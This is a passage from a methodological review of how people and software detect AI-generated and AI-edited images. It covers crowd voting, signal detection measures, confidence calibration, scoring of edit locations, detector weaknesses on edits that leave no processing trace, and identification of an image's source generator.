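A collection can average 62% and still contain many pictures of this kind. The table compares two collections on which a single judge averages 62%. In the first, every picture has a 62% success rate, while in the second, half the pictures have a rate of 90% and the other half 34%.

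| Pictures | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 62% | 62% | 68% | 77% |
| Half at 90%, half at 34% | 62% | 62% | 58% |
| One picture at 12% | 12% | 4% | 0.2% |

In the mixed collection, three voters are no more accurate than one, and nine are less accurate. A very large crowd would be right on almost all of the easy pictures and almost none of the hard ones, so its score would approach 50%. Voting cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but it reinforces those that most people share, such as mistaking a dramatic photograph for an AI picture. To predict whether a crowd will help, an experimenter needs to know people's success rate on each picture as well as the average.

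Experiments on still images have given mixed results. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, found that larger crowds did better, but averaging two answers from the same person helped little, presumably because people repeat their own mistakes.

A simple majority vote worked best for small crowds, while a method called "surprisingly popular" worked better for larger ones. In this method, each person answers and estimates how many others will agree. The crowd's verdict is the answer that is more common than people predicted. A correct minority can win this way if its members know that most people will disagree with them.

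Dunn and colleagues pooled the answers of eight people at a time. Dolan reports that this improved accuracy for super-recognizers but not for ordinary volunteers. Pooling should make little difference when judges are right only half the time.

Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, also found that a simple average of people's judgments failed on StyleGAN2 faces, because the errors were systematic. They then used 32 faces with known answers to learn how each person's judgments related to the truth, and used this to correct that person's other judgments. For example, if someone tends to call AI faces real, the correction can count "real" from that person as evidence for AI. With these corrections, the crowd succeeded. However, the method requires pictures with known answers, and a correction learned on one generator's faces might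 be wrong for another's.

Discussion differs from voting because one person can find evidence that settles the matter for everyone. On the Reddit forum that Elmas studied, the community's verdict was right on 129 of 179 photo posts, or 72%. Only about 4% of individual comments traced a picture or video to its source, but such evidence appeared about four times as often in the summaries of the community's reasoning. Even with discussion, the forum was still biased toward answering "AI", and the odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month.

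### Which judges suit which purpose

To estimate how often the public mistakes AI pictures for photographs, researchers should test people who resemble the public, on the devices they normally use and without special training. Recruiting a set number from each age group prevents the age imbalance in Kim and Kim's sample. If the sample is still too young, researchers can weight each age group's scores by its share of the population. Publishing the scores by age and device lets others reweight them for a different audience.

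An employer deciding whether a detector should assist its image examiners needs a different score. The examiners should have the training, tools and time they have on the job, and judge the kinds of pictures they receive there. It makes sense to test them again some weeks after any training. The test should include enough real photographs to show whether the training has made them too suspicious.

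To find out whether anyone can see a difference, researchers should look for the best judges they can find rather than rely on average viewers, train them, and try pooling their answers. They should select judges using one set of pictures and score them on another, or they will mistake some lucky guessers for experts. The best score found this way is a minimum for what people can do, since better training may raise it.

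## Scoring a real-or-AI test

Like the Microsoft quiz, *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* used mostly AI-generated images (three quarters of the total). The 161 participants judged 32 images each and were right about 65% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always answering "AI", even though they could clearly tell some of the images apart.

People called 61% of the AI images AI (the hit rate) and 22% of the real images AI (the false-alarm rate). They therefore correctly identified 61% of the AI images and 78% of the real ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of those two figures, about 70%. Anyone who answers "AI" every time gets 100% of the AI images right and none of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50% whatever the mix of images.

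### Sensitivity and criterion

Two people with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes, one by calling almost every picture real and the other by calling almost every picture fake. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) therefore recommends measures from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to perceive a difference from their tendency to favor one answer.

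The theory assumes that every image leaves the viewer with a weaker or stronger impression of being AI-generated. These impressions form one bell curve for real photographs and another for AI images. The viewer answers "AI" whenever the impression is stronger than some personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. Both follow from the two rates:

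d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z finds the point on a standard bell curve that has a given percentage of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the center. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. In spreadsheets, the function is usually called NORM.S.INV. A d' of 0 means people can't tell the images apart. A positive c means they lean toward answering "real", and a negative c means they lean toward "AI". Some papers, including *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, reverse the sign of c, so comparing c between papers requires checking which sign each one uses.

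*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* randomly assigned 192 people to judge images from its collection, RRDataset, that showed either everyday scenes or newsworthy subjects such as wars, disasters and public health. The news group correctly identified only 39.64% of the AI images but 79.40% of the real ones, so its false-alarm rate, the share of real images judged to be AI, was 20.60%.

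- z(39.64%) is about −0.26, and z(20.60%) is about −0.82.
- d' = −0.26 − (−0.82) = 0.56
- c = −(−0.26 − 0.82) / 2 = 0.54

A hit rate under 50% can still be better than chance. People who are guessing call real and AI images "AI" equally often, but this group called AI images "AI" almost twice as often as real ones. They could tell the images apart a little and leaned toward answering "real". The everyday group correctly identified 58.29% of the AI images and 80.05% of the real ones, which gives a d' of about 1.05 and a c of about 0.32.

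The untrained super-recognizers tested by Gray and colleagues had a hit rate of 41%, about the same as the news group's, but their d' was only 0.02 because they called real faces AI nearly as often as they did AI faces. The ordinary participants in that experiment did perform below chance. Those recruited through the website Prolific had a d' of −0.49, meaning that AI faces looked more real to them than photographs did. A d' too far below zero to be luck shows that people are responding to a visible difference but misinterpreting it.

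The formulas fail when someone catches every AI image or none, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. This happens often in short tests. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of AI images, and adjusts the false alarms in the same way. Ten hits out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With this correction, a perfect score on ten AI and ten real images gives a d' of about 3.4. A perfect score on a longer test gives a higher d', so top scores from tests of different lengths aren't comparable.

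### Damaged copies and a second attempt

The RRDataset test also measured how well people judge images that have circulated online. Each person judged 20 real and 20 AI images in each of three forms: original, transmitted and re-digitized. The researchers sent the transmitted images through services such as WhatsApp, Instagram and Telegram between two and six times. They made the re-digitized images by printing an image or showing it on a screen, then scanning or photographing the result. Participants then saw two labeled example images in these forms and took the test again.

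| Subject and form | AI images caught, before and after examples | Real images recognized, before and after | d', before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 65%, 66% | 82%, 85% | 1.28, 1.47 |
| Everyday, transmitted | 47%, 66% | 72%, 79% | 0.49, 1.21 |
| Everyday, re-digitized | 42%, 63% | 84%, 80% | 0.77, 1.17 |
| News, original | 46%, 59% | 84%, 80% | 0.91, 1.05 |
| News, transmitted | 23%, 42% | 79%, 82% | 0.08, 0.70 |
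| News, re-digitized | 29%, 38% | 65%, 87% | −0.16, 0.82 |

(The d' values are calculations from the group averages.)

The 39.64% in the worked example averages six quite different results. The group's first attempt gave a d' of 0.91 on original news images, close to zero on transmitted ones, and slightly negative on re-digitized ones. Two thirds of the pictures were damaged copies, so the average needs that caveat when quoted as people's ability to spot AI news pictures.

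Across both groups, the hit rate rose from 42% to 56% after the examples, and accuracy on real images rose from 78% to 82%. Sensitivity roughly doubled, from 0.56 to 1.06, while c fell only from 0.48 to 0.38, so people had not simply become more suspicious. It is less certain that the examples caused the improvement, because no group took the test twice without seeing them. The test used 240 images, 120 for each group, which suggests that people judged the same pictures both times.

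At the end, the researchers asked participants which answer they tended to choose when they couldn't decide. In the news group 89% said "AI", as did 70% of the everyday group, which the researchers describe as a crisis of trust. But the news group had called only about 30% of the images AI when half of them were. People can be badly wrong about their own leanings, so it's better to calculate c from their answers about the images.

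### One headline number

*MiRAGeNews* (Huang, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) tested people on pairs of news images and captions. Half the pairs were real and came from news publishers. For each of the others, GPT-4 wrote a misleading caption and an image generator illustrated it. Each of 112 graduate students judged 20 pairs, and the verdict on each pair was the majority vote of three students.

The paper's abstract reports the human result as an F1 score of 60%. F1 combines the hit rate (recall) with precision, the share of "AI" verdicts that are right. It is twice their product divided by their sum. The students' precision was 89%, but they caught only 45.8% of the generated pairs. They also recognized 97% of the real pairs, which the F1 score barely reflects.

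The students did better than random guessing, although the researchers describe their performance as about equal to it. Their balanced accuracy was 71.4%, and their hit and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.0. They could tell the pairs apart fairly well but rarely answered "generated". With the same sensitivity and no bias toward either answer, their balanced accuracy would have been about 81%. Calling every pair generated would have given an F1 score of 67%, higher than theirs.

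The rates describe judgments of the picture and caption as a pair, so it's also unclear how much of the result concerns images. The students judged the two separately, but the researchers counted a verdict as "generated" if either one aroused suspicion. A clumsy caption could therefore produce a hit even when the picture raised no suspicion.

F1 also depends on the ratio of AI images to photographs. Each participant in *Human vs. AI* saw 40 AI images and 20 photographs, and people recognized 90% of the photographs and 80% of the AI images. Yet the F1 score was lower for photographs (0.78) than for AI images (0.86), because there were twice as many AI images and the missed ones made up a large share of the images people called real. A paper that reports F1 should also give the hit rate and false-alarm rate.

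### Why more people can't make up for too few images

Every score comes from a sample of people and a sample of images, and different samples would have given a different score. If everyone judges the same images, the squared standard error of the average is roughly

P/n + S/m + E/(nm)

where n is the number of people, m is the number of images, P is the variance between people, S is the variance between images, and E is what remains. Adding people shrinks the first and last terms but does nothing to S/m.

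Suppose success rates on individual images have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 images, the S/m term alone gives a standard error of 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. As an estimate for images in general, the score could be 9 points too high or too low, even if 10,000 people took the test and produced 200,000 judgments.

In *Judging AI-generated paintings* (2026), Huang, Shen and Gan showed 356 people six pairs of paintings, each a human work and an AI counterpart, and asked which was AI-generated. The average score was 54.9% (95% confidence interval 52.5% to 57.3%), clearly above chance for those six pairs. But scores for individual pairs ranged from 86.2% to 32.6% for Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, where two thirds of people took the original for the AI version.

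The interval accounts only for differences between people. Treating the six pairs as a sample of possible pairs gives a much wider interval, from about 35% to 75%. Leaving out the easiest pair would lower the average to 48.7%. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would do better than chance on other paintings.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers often show many people a few faces or words and then draw conclusions about faces or words in general. In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, the usual analysis overstated the evidence most when many participants saw few stimuli. Correcting the analysis reduced the standardized effect by 67% with 64 people and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 people and 64 stimuli.

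The remedy is a model that treats both images and people as random samples, like the one Högemann and colleagues used. According to the tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, this is no harder to run than a model with one kind of sample. Experimenters can also give each person a different set of images from a large pool. Westfall and colleagues note that the usual analysis is correct if no two people see the same image.

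A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval's meaning depends on whether those repetitions would use new images or only new people.

Wide intervals also make scores harder to compare. In Tan and colleagues' test of faked legal evidence, people wrongly called 51.3% of real receipts synthetic, with an interval of 42.4% to 60.1%. The figure for real photographs of household damage was 28.6%, but it came from only 28 judgments and had an interval of 15.3% to 47.1%. That interval is too wide to show whether people accept these photographs more or less readily than real pictures of product defects, for which the figure was 27.5%. All these intervals are probably still too narrow for general claims, because each category had only 20 real images and the calculation treats every judgment as independent.

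### What moves the criterion

A test's instructions can change people's answers without changing how well they tell real images from AI ones. If the organizer announces that only one image in five is AI-generated, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before answering "AI". The value of c that maximizes correct answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of real to AI images, divided by d'. With a d' of 2, this is ln(4)/2, or about 0.7, and a person would catch 62% of the AI images. With the news group's d' of 0.56, it is about 2.5, and a person would call nearly every image real and catch just over 1% of the AI images, so a tiny hit rate can be a reasonable response to the instructions.

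*Represented but misread* (2026) uses this kind of announcement to check language models that judge whether a text is AI-generated. The researchers told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated, which should change c but not d'.

People's answers also depend on how common each kind of image is. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people looked for targets in pictures. They found 58% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. When only a tenth did, they found 40% but also made fewer false alarms. The rates imply that d' hardly changed, at 2.3 and 2.4, while c rose from about 0.9 to 1.5. Similarly, participants checking identity documents in *You shall not pass* made more errors on whichever kind was rarer, matching or mismatching faces. Josephs (2023) found that people were also more likely to fall for deepfake videos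 when these were rare.

People who get no feedback and aren't told the mix of real and AI items may assume it is about even. In the test that was three quarters AI, participants answered "AI" 51% of the time. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports an experiment in which either 4 or 16 of 20 speeches were fake. Participants weren't told how many, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

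Warnings can have a stronger effect, because they tell people that there is something to find. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that people who watched a deepfake of Tom Cruise without a warning were no more likely than others to notice anything odd. When people were then told that at least one of five videos was a deepfake and asked which, 60.7% of those who picked a single video chose a genuine one. Random picking would have chosen a genuine one 80% of the time. The warning led people to find some fakes, but also to mistake many real videos for fakes.

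A warning may also raise d' by making people look more carefully. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* describes an experiment in which leading people to expect synthetic faces improved some of their classifications. Researchers therefore need to report both d' and c to show what a warning or training did. The talk that Kamali and colleagues gave to intelligence analysts raised d' by 0.36, while c moved by −0.12, too little to rule out chance. That small shift toward "AI" is hard to reconcile with the larger gain on real photographs in the main analysis, so it's unclear how the talk affected the analysts' tendency to answer "AI".

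Players of online games have come to hunt for AI images, which makes the games an extreme form of warning. Players may also change their strategy if the game reveals the correct answer after each picture or deducts points for false accusations. In the Microsoft quiz, the two rates give a c of about −0.04, which is almost neutral. People scrolling through a news feed have no particular reason to doubt a picture, so they would probably lean much further toward "real" and catch fewer AI images than the quiz players did.

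A "not sure" option also changes the rates. In the test by Tan and colleagues, people chose it for 146 of 2,720 answers. The researchers excluded these and reported an accuracy of 64.8%. Counting them as wrong would lower it to 61.3%. The effect on the false-alarm rate is larger because 94 of the 146 were about real images. The reported rate was 35.8%, but it could have been anywhere from 33% to 40% if those people had been forced to choose. The conclusions hold because so few answers were unsure, but a test where people skip a third of the images would be hard to compare with one that allows no skipping.

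Leaning can also vary with the type of picture. Tan and colleagues' participants were suspicious of receipts, with a c of about −0.3, but slightly trusting of damaged electronics, at about +0.2. Sensitivity was fairly similar, at 0.5 for receipts and 0.7 for electronics. Participants may have applied different standards to the two, or receipts, both real and fake, may look more artificial than pictures of damaged electronics. The formula for c can't distinguish these explanations.

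Sometimes the criterion explains nothing. Kim and colleagues found that adults from their 20s to their 60s all had a c near zero while d' fell with age. Older participants scored lower because they were worse at telling the portraits apart, and telling them to be more suspicious would not have helped. (The same analysis works for vision-language models, whose leanings can be far more extreme.)

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

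Many tests also ask people how sure they are of their answers. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the calibration of this confidence from its sensitivity. Confidence is well calibrated if people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time, and sensitive if people are more confident when right than when wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 99% in every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but the person is far too confident in the wrong ones.

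To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Tan and colleagues asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 7, which they converted to probabilities from 50% to 100%. People who chose 7 were right 82% of the time, and those who chose 2 were right only about 30% of the time, so the ratings were informative but too high. The average rating of 5.18 corresponds to 85% confidence, 20 points above their accuracy, and the expected calibration error was 0.20.

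That figure depends on how the ratings are converted to percentages, since someone who picks 5 out of 7 hasn't claimed to be 83% sure. Asking people for a percentage avoids the problem. The rise in accuracy with confidence doesn't depend on the conversion, and other tests show a similar link. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people were less certain when they were wrong, and that the difference was clearer for faces than for voices.

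Confidence can still be a poor guide to accuracy when the images look different. In the RRDataset test, people felt somewhat or very certain about 51.8% of original images, 38.3% of transmitted ones and 22.7% of re-digitized ones. Yet they were about equally accurate on the transmitted and re-digitized images. A photograph of a screen looks odd, which may have made people doubt themselves unnecessarily.

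Papers that call people overconfident can mean different things. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, distinguishes overestimation (expecting a higher score than one gets), overplacement (ranking oneself too high among other people) and overprecision (being too certain of one's answers). One can occur without the others. For example, someone who correctly expects to get 12 out of 20 has not overestimated, but may still have been certain about several of the 8 wrong answers. To measure all three, a test needs a confidence rating for every image, a guess at the total score, and a guess at how other people did.

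## Testing people on edited photographs

Most of the scores so far come from images that are entirely real or entirely AI-generated, but an edited photograph is mostly real. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed people a picture that included a suspension bridge. The researchers had removed two links between the columns of the bridge's tower and changed nothing else, so viewers had to find the right spot.

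The main finding of *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) is that people can look at an edit and still miss it. In the study, 59 people judged 60 photographs while their webcams tracked where they looked. The edits were large or small, and plausible or implausible.

*Seeing the Edit* (2026) points out that knowing what changed in an image doesn't prove that the change left identifiable evidence. An experimenter may therefore know exactly where an edit is without knowing whether anyone could find it. The researchers gave software the original photographs and the editing instructions, then had it explain how a viewer could tell that the images were edited. Human reviewers rated the explanations fully acceptable only 19.3% of the time and unacceptable 17.8% of the time.

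### Scoring answers about location

Experimenters can ask people whether a photograph was edited, where it was edited, or both. They can score answers to the first question as they would in a real-or-AI test, but they need a different method to score answers about location.

The simplest way to test whether people can locate an edit is to divide the photograph into a grid. In their first experiment, Nightingale and colleagues used nine boxes and asked people to click the one that contained the edit. They accepted any box that included part of the edit or nearby evidence of it. Since the edits touched about two boxes on average, a random click was right 24% of the time. That rate ranged from 15% for altered shadows to 48% for photographs with four kinds of edit at once.

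But people don't click at random. They may never suspect a patch of empty sky, for example. In a second experiment with 12 boxes, the researchers also had people guess a location in unedited photographs. Of these guesses, 23% landed on boxes that were edited in other versions of the same photographs, compared with 17% for random clicks. 23% is the fairer chance level because it reflects where people tend to guess.

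If people outline the edit instead, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the outline and the true edit divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect outline scores 1, and one that misses the edit completely scores 0. Suppose an edit covers 10% of a picture and someone marks a region of the same size, but only half of that region overlaps the edit. The shared area is 5% of the picture and the total is 15%, so the IoU is 0.33.

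Someone who finds the right object but circles it loosely can get a low score. *ManipShield* (2025) describes a strict qualifying test in which annotators had to score above 0.7 against experts' markings on 50 edited images.

IoU has no fixed chance level. Someone who marks the whole picture scores the fraction of it that was edited, which is 0.04 for an edit that covers 4% and 0.5 for one that covers half. An average of 0.3 is therefore good for small edits but poor for large ones, so a paper that reports IoU should also give the average size of the edits.

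Location scores can also hide false alarms, because an unedited photograph has no true region to find. Someone who marks a suspicious spot in every picture loses no points for it unless the test includes unedited photographs and scores them separately. *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) reports each detector's accuracy on whether an image was edited, its average IoU, and a measure that combines the two.

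In *Multiverse Through Deepfakes* (2025), 18 people were right about 61.67% of images and had an average overlap score (IoU) of 24.96%. The overlap score compares the "levels" of manipulation that people named with the actual levels, not areas of the picture. It therefore doesn't show how well people can point to an edit, although the paper takes it as evidence that they struggle to identify the edited regions.

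### Experiments with hand-made edits

Nightingale, Wade and Watson edited the photographs by hand, using ordinary photo software. They airbrushed faces, added or removed objects, distorted the geometry of buildings or trees, changed shadows, or did all four in one picture. Each participant judged ten photographs, half of them edited.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 707 | 659 |
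| Unedited photographs recognized | 72% | 58% |
| Edited photographs recognized | 60% | 65% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Edits located | 45% | 56% |
| Chance level for location | 24% | 17% or 23% |

The two location scores aren't directly comparable because in the first experiment only people who had called a photograph edited chose a box, while in the second everyone did.

In the second experiment, people correctly called a photograph edited but chose the wrong box in 18% of cases, which is more than a quarter of their correct "edited" verdicts. They got both answers right only about 47% of the time. The researchers recommend this stricter score for legal settings, where it matters exactly what is fake.

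In another 10% of cases, people called an edited photograph unedited but then chose the right box. That is about 29% of the edited photographs they missed, only a little above the 23% expected by chance. So people who missed an edit usually had little idea where it was.

The researchers were surprised that people did better at locating edits (33 points above the fairer chance level) than at detecting them (12 points above chance). One possible reason is that people locate an edit by comparing parts of the same picture, so it doesn't matter how readily they call pictures edited. The generous scoring of boxes may also have raised the location scores.

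People noticed edits more often when more had changed. Across the 30 edited photographs in the second experiment, the amount of change in color and brightness correlated at 0.80 with the share of people who recognized the edit, although nobody had seen the originals. Physical impossibility mattered less than the researchers had expected. People did better with added or removed objects than with impossible shadows or distorted geometry. Each kind of edit appeared in only six photographs, though, so the ranking might differ with other pictures.

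Nightingale, Wade and colleagues (2019), in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?*, examined why impossible scenes fool people. In a scene with a single light source, straight lines from points on the shadows through the matching points on the objects all meet at the light. A similar rule applies to reflections in a flat mirror. Objects pasted in from another photograph often break these rules, and an analyst can check by drawing the lines.

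People rarely seem to do anything similar by eye. In earlier work by Farid and Bravo, people looked at simple computer-generated shapes. They almost always noticed shadows that ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance with subtler errors.

In the 2019 experiments, participants viewed computer-generated city scenes and knew which object to check. One group of 102 people judged whether a lamppost's shadow matched the others and were right 61% of the time. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones. Another group could rotate the shadow, but placed only 51% of shadows within 10 degrees of the correct position.

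People's scores on reflections depended on the size of the error. When a street sign's reflection was off by about 1 degree, people scored 50%, no better than guessing. Two other groups saw errors of 2.4 and 3.5 degrees from a more helpful camera angle and scored 62% and 73%.

People would probably do worse on an ordinary photograph, where nobody tells them which object to check. Every test scene contained enough information to work out the answer with straight lines, so the low scores show how poorly people use this evidence by eye.

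### What detectors read in an AI edit

Many AI editing tools convert the whole photograph into a compressed form, fill in the chosen area, and then rebuild the entire picture. Rebuilding slightly changes even the parts outside that area. In particular, it weakens the fine random noise from the camera's sensor, which leaves a faint trace across the picture.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested whether detectors respond to the edit itself or to the processing trace in the surrounding image. They compared ordinary AI edits with versions that had exactly the same edit but no trace in the surroundings. They tested 16 detectors, including the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine, and 153 people from ten countries. Each person judged 20 images, one at a time, as real or AI-edited, with no time limit or feedback.

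| Judge | Ordinary edits caught | Trace-free edits caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy, ordinary and trace-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63.8% | 56.2% | 28.4% | 67.7%, 63.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 83.4% | 10.2% | about 1% | 91.4%, 54.8% |
| Sightengine | 86.2% | 12.0% | about 1% | 92.6%, 55.5% |

(People's balanced accuracy and the detectors' false-alarm rates are calculations from the published figures.)

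A detector that recognized the edit itself should have done about equally well on both versions. Instead, the two commercial detectors missed nearly nine out of ten edits once the trace was gone. A lower cut-off wouldn't have helped much, because these detectors would score a trace-free edit higher than a real photograph only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Further tests confirmed that Corvi2023, a detector from academic research, scored well on ordinary edits because it recognized a processing step. It flagged 91% of real photographs that had gone through the same compression and rebuilding with nothing edited, but only 11% of trace-free edits. When given only the unedited surroundings of ordinary edits, it was about 95% accurate, as good as with the whole picture. A detector like this can flag an unaltered photograph and pass one with a false object in it. Some widely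 used editing software already makes trace-free edits.

Another detector, B-Free, did better than those detectors and better than people. It caught 64.9% of trace-free edits while wrongly flagging only about 3% of real photographs. It caught 51% of edits that covered up to 5% of the picture and 99% of those that covered more than 40%, which suggests that it can recognize the edit itself if it is large enough. But three quarters of the edits in the collection covered a fifth of the picture or less.

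The researchers also trained several detectors on trace-free edits, and the best reached 75% accuracy. Software can therefore learn to find some signal in these edits, but the improvement carried over poorly to an editing model that the detectors hadn't trained on.

Removing the trace made the task harder for people too, mostly in pictures of faces. When the edit lay outside the most eye-catching part of a face picture, people caught 70.6% of ordinary edits but only 55.1% of trace-free ones. In the same comparison for indoor scenes without faces, the rates were almost equal, at 57.9% and 57.3%. Rebuilding a picture can subtly distort a face even when the edit is elsewhere. People seem to notice these distortions, so they were partly responding to the same processing as the detectors.

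People flagged 56.2% of trace-free edits as edited, about twice the 28.4% of real photographs they flagged, and their d' fell only from 0.92 to 0.73. Nebioglu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that people and machines fail together and that people are "close to guessing" on trace-free edits. The 56.2% is a hit rate, so it should be compared with the 28.4%, not with 50%. People's performance also fell far less than the commercial detectors' did. The detectors' 55% is an average over real and edited images, and the equivalent figure for people is 64%, though this comparison is rough because each detector judged 1,000 images and each person only 20.

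If all the edited images have gone through an AI tool and the real ones haven't, people and detectors can both use that difference to score well without recognizing a single edit. Test designers can remove the clue by putting the unedited photographs through the same processing.

### Edits in which nothing looks wrong

Detectors that mark the location of an edit have a related weakness. In *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI editors to make two versions of a photograph, replacing the same object with something plausible in one and something strange in the other. For example, a chair at a formal dinner table could become a different chair or a traffic barrier. The collection contains 47,747 such pairs from 6,500 photographs.

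The researchers ran nine publicly available detectors on three sets of photographs, which gave 27 comparisons. Average IoU was lower for the plausible edits in 26 of them. The difference remained in almost every comparison when the researchers used only pairs with edits of nearly equal size, or only pairs in which the pixels had changed by similar amounts.

The detectors scored low on both kinds of edit, with averages ranging from 0.02 to 0.27 on plausible edits and from 0.03 to 0.29 on strange ones. The plausible edits covered about 32% of the picture on average, so marking the whole picture every time would have scored about 0.32, more than any detector. The detectors were more useful on small edits. For plausible edits that covered less than 5% of the picture, a detector called IML-ViT averaged between 0.25 and 0.32, while marking the whole picture would have scored below 0.05.

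Three experts then reviewed 500 pairs and rated how well the recorded outline matched the visible edit. The average was about 4.6 out of 5 for both strange and plausible edits. The experts found the intended oddity in 372 of the 500 strange edits. All nine detectors located the strange edit better than the plausible one in those 372 pairs, but only three did in the other 128. This supports the researchers' view that the detectors rely partly on whether something looks out of place, though they acknowledge that strange edits could also leave stronger machine-readable traces.

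The experts were doing a quality check, comparing known edits against recorded outlines. Their ratings therefore don't provide a human baseline for how often someone who sees only the edited picture would notice the change or find it.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried the detectors on 500 unedited photographs that look odd because of perspective or viewpoint. Depending on the detector, 1.8% to 100% of these photographs had at least one pixel marked as edited. The researchers give no comparable figures for ordinary photographs, so it's unclear how many of these false alarms were due to the photographs' odd appearance.

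### What people can still contribute

People seem to notice botched edits much more often than successful ones. *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) started with about 609,000 AI-edited images. Software compared each image with its original and discarded 56.5% of them because the requested change was missing or the AI had made other prominent changes. Annotators called the discarded images manipulated 69.7% of the time. They called the remaining images manipulated 46.1% of the time and real 44.9% of the time, and gave similar answers for real photographs. People could therefore look fairly capable on a test of unfiltered edits but score close to chance on one that used only successful edits from the same tools.

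People can help most when the problem is in what the picture shows. A person can see that a traffic barrier doesn't belong at a dinner table, and someone who knows a bridge may notice that part of it is missing. People can also prevent false alarms when a genuine photograph looks impossible, by working out that the viewpoint explains it or looking up where it came from. Zhuang and colleagues made both checks by hand to confirm that their 500 odd-looking photographs were genuine.

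A viewer's judgment is much less reliable when someone has smoothed a face, moved a shadow by a few degrees or replaced one ordinary chair with another. If the picture makes sense and the edit is clean, the fact that it looks fine to a viewer is very weak evidence that nobody has changed it. Drawing lines through the shadows or finding the original photograph would be a better check.

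## Testing people on which source made an image

Someone who knows an image is AI-generated may still need to know which generator made it, for instance to hold the right company responsible. In a source identification test, the judge picks each image's source from a list that often includes "real", and the main score is accuracy.

With thirteen sources, a judge can be wrong about each image in twelve ways, so researchers often publish a confusion table as well. It has a row for each true source and a column for each answer, and each cell shows how often the judge gave that answer to images from that source. If most errors on Midjourney 6 fall in the column for Midjourney 5.2, the judge is mostly recognizing the product and getting the version wrong when it misidentifies those images.

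The same table can also be used to score how well people tell real images from AI-generated ones. A judge who mistakes a Midjourney image for a DALL-E one has named the wrong source but has still correctly identified the image as AI-generated. With twelve generators and only one set of real photographs, AI images far outnumber real ones, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are better scores for this simpler test than accuracy.

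### One researcher and thirteen sources

The best software that Xu and colleagues trained on real photographs and images from their twelve generators named the right source 90.96% of the time. One of the researchers, who had a lot of experience with AI images, sorted 650 images by source and got 242 right, or 37.23%. Random guessing would get 7.69%.

The researcher found real photographs fairly easy to recognize from their natural style and from details such as hands and text, which generators often got wrong. Some generators also had a recognizable look. DALL-E 3 images tended to be surreal and cartoonish, DALL-E 2 images oddly sharp, and Midjourney images cinematic. Latent Consistency Models (LCM), which generate an image in only a few steps, sometimes made images too smooth. The sources that were hard to identify were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, SDXL and its faster version SDXL Turbo,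 Stable Cascade, and Kandinsky 2.1. These are one person's impressions, without a score for each source.

In most computer vision tasks, human performance is the target for software. But Xu and colleagues argue that software is far better than people at identifying which source made an image, and that people need its help.

### Correcting for the number of answers

A score of 37% looks much worse than the 62% that people averaged in the Microsoft quiz, but the quiz had only two answers. A common correction divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible:

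(score − chance) / (100% − chance)

The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The researcher gets (37.23 − 7.69) / (100 − 7.69), or 0.32, and the quiz players get (62 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.24. The researcher therefore did better relative to guessing, despite having the lower percentage.

If judges guess evenly among all the options whenever they don't know the answer, the corrected score is the share of answers they know. On that assumption, the researcher knew the source of about a third of the images. But people can usually rule out some options. A judge who could sort the images into five groups of sources without error, but had to guess within each group, would get 5/13 right, or 38%, almost the same as the researcher. So the researcher may have known some sources and had no idea about the rest, or may have recognized the general type of most images without knowing the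 exact source. A confusion table of the researcher's answers would help show which explanation is right.

The correction also doesn't make tests with different numbers of answers fully comparable. A judge who can always narrow the choice to two sources, but no further, gets 50% on a thirteen-source test, for a corrected score of 0.46. On a test with only those two sources, the same judge also gets 50%, but the corrected score is 0. The researcher's 0.32 therefore doesn't show that naming a generator is easier than telling AI images from photographs.

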